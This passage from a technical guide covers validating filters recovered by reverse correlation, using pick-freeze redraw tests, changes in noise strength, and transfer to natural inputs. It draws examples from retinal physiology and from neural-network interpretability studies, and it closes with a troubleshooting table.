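A lower score can come from an inaccurate filter, a poor response curve or a missing direction. Sampling error alone can lower the score substantially. For a ReLU unit with no threshold and 784 inputs, 10,000 noise samples give a filter estimate whose cosine with the true filter is about 0.95, and the best curve along that estimate explains only 87% of the variance. With a million samples, the figure is above 99%. If the score keeps rising towards 1 as the filter estimate improves, looking for a second filter is unnecessary.

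### Keeping the projection and redrawing the rest

Another test checks the filters without a response curve. Let P be the matrix that projects an input onto the recovered subspace.

1. Draw two independent white-noise inputs, x and y.
2. Combine them into x′ = Px + (I − P)y, which has the same filter outputs as x but is otherwise unrelated to it.
3. Record f(x) and f(x′), repeat for many pairs, and compute the correlation between the two activations.

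If the set of filters is complete, f(x) and f(x′) are equal for every pair. Otherwise, their correlation equals the share of the variance that the subspace explains.

To prove this, let m be the unit's mean activation over all inputs with the same projection Px. Once Px is fixed, f(x) and f(x′) are independent and both have mean m, so E[f(x)f(x′)] = E[m²]. Each has the overall mean E[m], so their covariance is E[m²] − E[m]², which is the variance of m. The inputs x and x′ have the same distribution, so both activations have variance Var(f). Therefore

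correlation between f(x) and f(x′) = Var(m)/Var(f).

Among all functions of the filter outputs, m predicts f with the smallest squared error. The correlation is therefore the highest R² that any response curve could reach with these filters. A correlation of 0.85 means that the filters explain 85% of the variance, so it should not be squared.

Statisticians call this method pick-freeze and the ratio a closed Sobol' index. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (Costa, Gadat and colleagues, 2025) states the result for a function of independent variables, where the investigator keeps some variables and redraws the others. The result also applies to filters, because Gaussian white noise has independent components along any set of perpendicular directions. The function need not be smooth, so the test also works for units whose activation jumps. Each pair takes two evaluations,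 and the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs.

For max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂), keeping only the direction of the average gives a correlation of 0.85, while keeping both filters gives 1. Comparing the correlation with the R² from fresh noise helps locate a fault. Suppose an investigator recovers both filters of z₁z₂ but models the response as one curve for z₁ plus another for z₂. The correlation is 1, but the model's R² is 0, so the fault lies in how the model combines the filter outputs.

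If the subspace is nearly complete, it is easier to estimate the missing share directly:

1 − correlation = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]/(2Var(f)).

*Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) uses a formula of this type, Jansen's, for the share that involves a given set of variables. At the other extreme, a single direction may explain very little. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) gives an unbiased estimator that works particularly well for shares below about 0.1, although it uses four sets of inputs instead of two. The classical estimator has a bias inversely proportional to the number of samples. For error bars, an investigator can use the central limit theorem proved in *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) or resample the pairs.

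The redraw test cannot detect superfluous directions, because keeping the entire input always gives a correlation of 1. To check a single direction, the investigator redraws only the component along it and keeps everything else. The amount by which the correlation then falls short of 1 is the share of the variance that involves this direction, alone or in combination with others. Costa and colleagues count (K + 1)n evaluations for K such shares, because all of them can reuse the same n original inputs. This check usefully supplements a significance test on eigenvalues. The investigator can also add directions one at a time and track the rise in correlation.

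When a response consists of discrete events, such as the spikes of the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, we can measure how much information a description captures instead of how much variance.

### Repeating with new samples and different noise

Two independent samples can give different eigenvectors for the same subspace, so it is better to compare the subspaces than the individual eigenvectors. If the columns of W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of perpendicular filters of length 1, the singular values of W₁ᵀW₂ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. Values near 1 mean that the estimates agree, although both can still miss the same direction.

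Changing the strength of the noise is more likely to reveal a missing direction. For z₁ + 0.2z₂z₃, suppose the investigator has found only the first filter. The redraw correlation depends on the standard deviation σ of the noise:

| Noise σ | Share explained by the first filter |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 50% |

Any smooth unit looks nearly linear under weak enough noise if its slope at the centre of the noise is not zero, so a high score at a small σ is weak evidence that the recovered description is adequate.

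The rotation of the average that Hong and colleagues describe gives a related check. The response curve should also stay the same when σ changes. If the description is complete, a curve fitted at σ = 1 predicts activations at σ = 2 wherever the filter outputs fall within the range covered at σ = 1.

### Testing on natural inputs

A model that predicts a unit well on noise may predict it poorly on real data. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂ − 4), where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of two filters. Under white noise of unit variance, the second term is nonzero for about one input in 32,000 and produces 0.001% of the variance, so a model with only the first filter would pass every test at that noise level. But if z₁ keeps the same distribution in real data while z₂ equals 10 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, that model explains only 49% of the variance.

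Tests on real data can also fail to reveal that the description is missing a direction. If two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equally bright, a model that uses the wrong one will predict almost as well as a model that uses the right one. Accurate prediction on held-out real data is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the description is adequate.

A physiological study suggests a good procedure for this test. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) fitted linear-nonlinear models to 172 marmoset cells, using either white noise or naturalistic movies. They then froze each model's spatial filters, refitted its temporal filters and response curve on the other type of stimulus, and tested its predictions there. The curve needs refitting because one measured on noise may not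 cover the filter outputs that occur in real data. If the refitted model still predicts poorly, the frozen spatial filters are probably the cause.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded firing rates when the filters came from the same type of stimulus, and the loss when they came from the other type.

| Cell type | Tested on noise | Loss with movie filters | Tested on movies | Loss with noise filters |
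|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Filters estimated from noise predicted responses to movies almost as well as filters estimated from movies. This is encouraging for reverse correlation, but Vystrčilová and colleagues caution that it does not mean the filters were nearly the same. The filters differed more in fine detail, whereas most of a movie's contrast is in broad patterns, which are easy to predict. In all four groups, the movie filters had a stronger surround, the region around a cell's centre where light has the opposite effect.

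Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt to the stimulus. A cell that does not adapt but has several filters could also produce different best-fitting filters for noise and movies, and their data do not fully distinguish the two explanations. The ambiguity is smaller for a feed-forward unit with frozen weights because it cannot adapt. If its best-fitting filter changes between noise and real data by more than the fitting error, a one-filter model with that type of curve is wrong.

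Other work on the retina is less favourable to simple models. Chichilnisky's model successfully predicted responses to new noise, but Chichilnisky left open how well it would describe responses to very different stimuli. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, conclude that models with one filter, or nearly so, fail to generalise to natural scenes even in the retina, and that natural movies seem to require networks of at least three layers. Flexible models can transfer well. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that a deep network trained on mouse responses to natural videos accurately predicted responses to noise patterns and static images. But that result supports describing neurons with a large network, not with a short list of filters.

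The redraw test has to change for natural inputs, because the part of an image outside the subspace is no longer independent of the part inside. The proof still holds if the investigator draws the outside part from real inputs that have the same projection onto the subspace. A large dataset contains many pairs of inputs whose filter outputs nearly match when there are only one or two filters, but close matches become rare with more filters.

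An alternative is to replace the rest with noise, as Felsen and colleagues did for their matched random images. They described each 12-by-12-pixel image as a sum of 144 perpendicular patterns, including the cell's recovered filters. They kept the filters' coefficients, drew the others at random and rescaled those to preserve the overall contrast. Such rescaling also makes sense for networks that normalise their activations, where a change in overall contrast could alter the response by itself. The complex cells' higher sensitivity to natural images held even in the four cells for which they had matched both filters at once, so a correlation between the two filter outputs in natural images cannot explain it.

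### Transfer in artificial networks

Evidence from networks comes mostly from methods related to reverse correlation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined feature visualisations, synthetic images that an optimiser adjusts until they strongly excite a unit. It compared the activations these images produce in Inception-V1, an image classifier, with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. A visualisation can therefore excite the final unit through different intermediate units than a photograph does. White noise looks even less like a photograph, so the same concern applies to it, although the experiment did not test noise.

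Geirhos and colleagues also modified a layer of ResNet-50 by adding ReLU units that stayed off for natural images but turned on for the visualisations. All 512 visualisations in the layer became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change. This proves that a unit's response to synthetic inputs need not constrain its response to real ones, though the manipulation was deliberate and does not show how often training produces such units.

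A low-dimensional description can also fail when the inputs used to derive it and the inputs used to test it are both realistic. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets, then reduced the 32-dimensional vectors that control the second layer's attention to four dimensions. On sequences with familiar bracket structures, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified version often differed from it. Simplified versions of larger models trained on Java code also matched the original models less closely on other programming languages.

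Balogh found a similar problem with a list of 221 tokens for which the linear replacement worked badly on one set of Wikipedia articles. How badly it worked for each token on those articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with how badly it worked for the same token on other Wikipedia articles. A description of where an approximation fails therefore needs to be tested on new data as much as the approximation does.

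### Changing the input along a recovered direction

The redraw test changes the parts of the input that the description treats as irrelevant. The investigator should also change the filter outputs and check that the activation changes by the predicted amount. For a filter w with norm 1, adding tw to an input x should change the activation from g(w·x) to g(w·x + t), regardless of the part of x orthogonal to w.

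For example, the unit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) has an activation of 0.2 at the input (0.9, 0.6, −1.1). Moving the input by 1 along the normalized filter (0.89, −0.45, 0) should raise the activation to 2.44. Moving it by 1 along the perpendicular direction (0.45, 0.89, 0) should leave the activation at 0.2. If the unit has several filters, changing two filter outputs together as well as separately is useful because a model that only adds their effects will miss an interaction.

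Starting from real inputs makes the test more relevant, as long as the changes are small enough to keep the inputs realistic. When Belrose and Rigg removed recovered directions from digit images, the network's accuracy fell about as much as that of its linear and quadratic approximations, so the approximations predicted the size of the effect.

Accurate prediction does not show that a model has the right mechanism. Virgili and Marre describe a deep network that reproduced how retinal cells respond when one flash is missing from a regular series. Its components suggested that the response came from several types of bipolar cell converging on one ganglion cell. Later work traced the response's timing to a type of amacrine cell whose inhibitory connections weaken with use. For an artificial unit, the investigator can settle such questions by changing the hidden units directly.

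### Common symptoms

The table lists problems that an investigator is likely to meet, with the most useful next steps.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average near zero, but the activation varies | Even response curve; rises and falls that cancel; too few samples | Compute the second-moment matrix; transform the activations; add noise around a real input |
| Blurred average | Several filters; one template at many positions; too few samples | Compare two halves of the data; run the redraw test; add noise around inputs that excite the unit |
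| Many weak eigenvalues | Sampling error; a curved feature set; memory of earlier inputs | Shuffle the activations; redraw each direction separately; recompute the average within slices; fix a recurrent unit's state |
| Good fit on noise only | Thresholds that noise rarely reaches; a response curve measured over too narrow a range | Refit the curve on real data; use stronger noise; add noise to real inputs or at a later layer |
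| Inactive unit | High threshold; a unit that no input in use can turn on | Record the value before the activation function; use stronger noise; look for real inputs that activate the unit |
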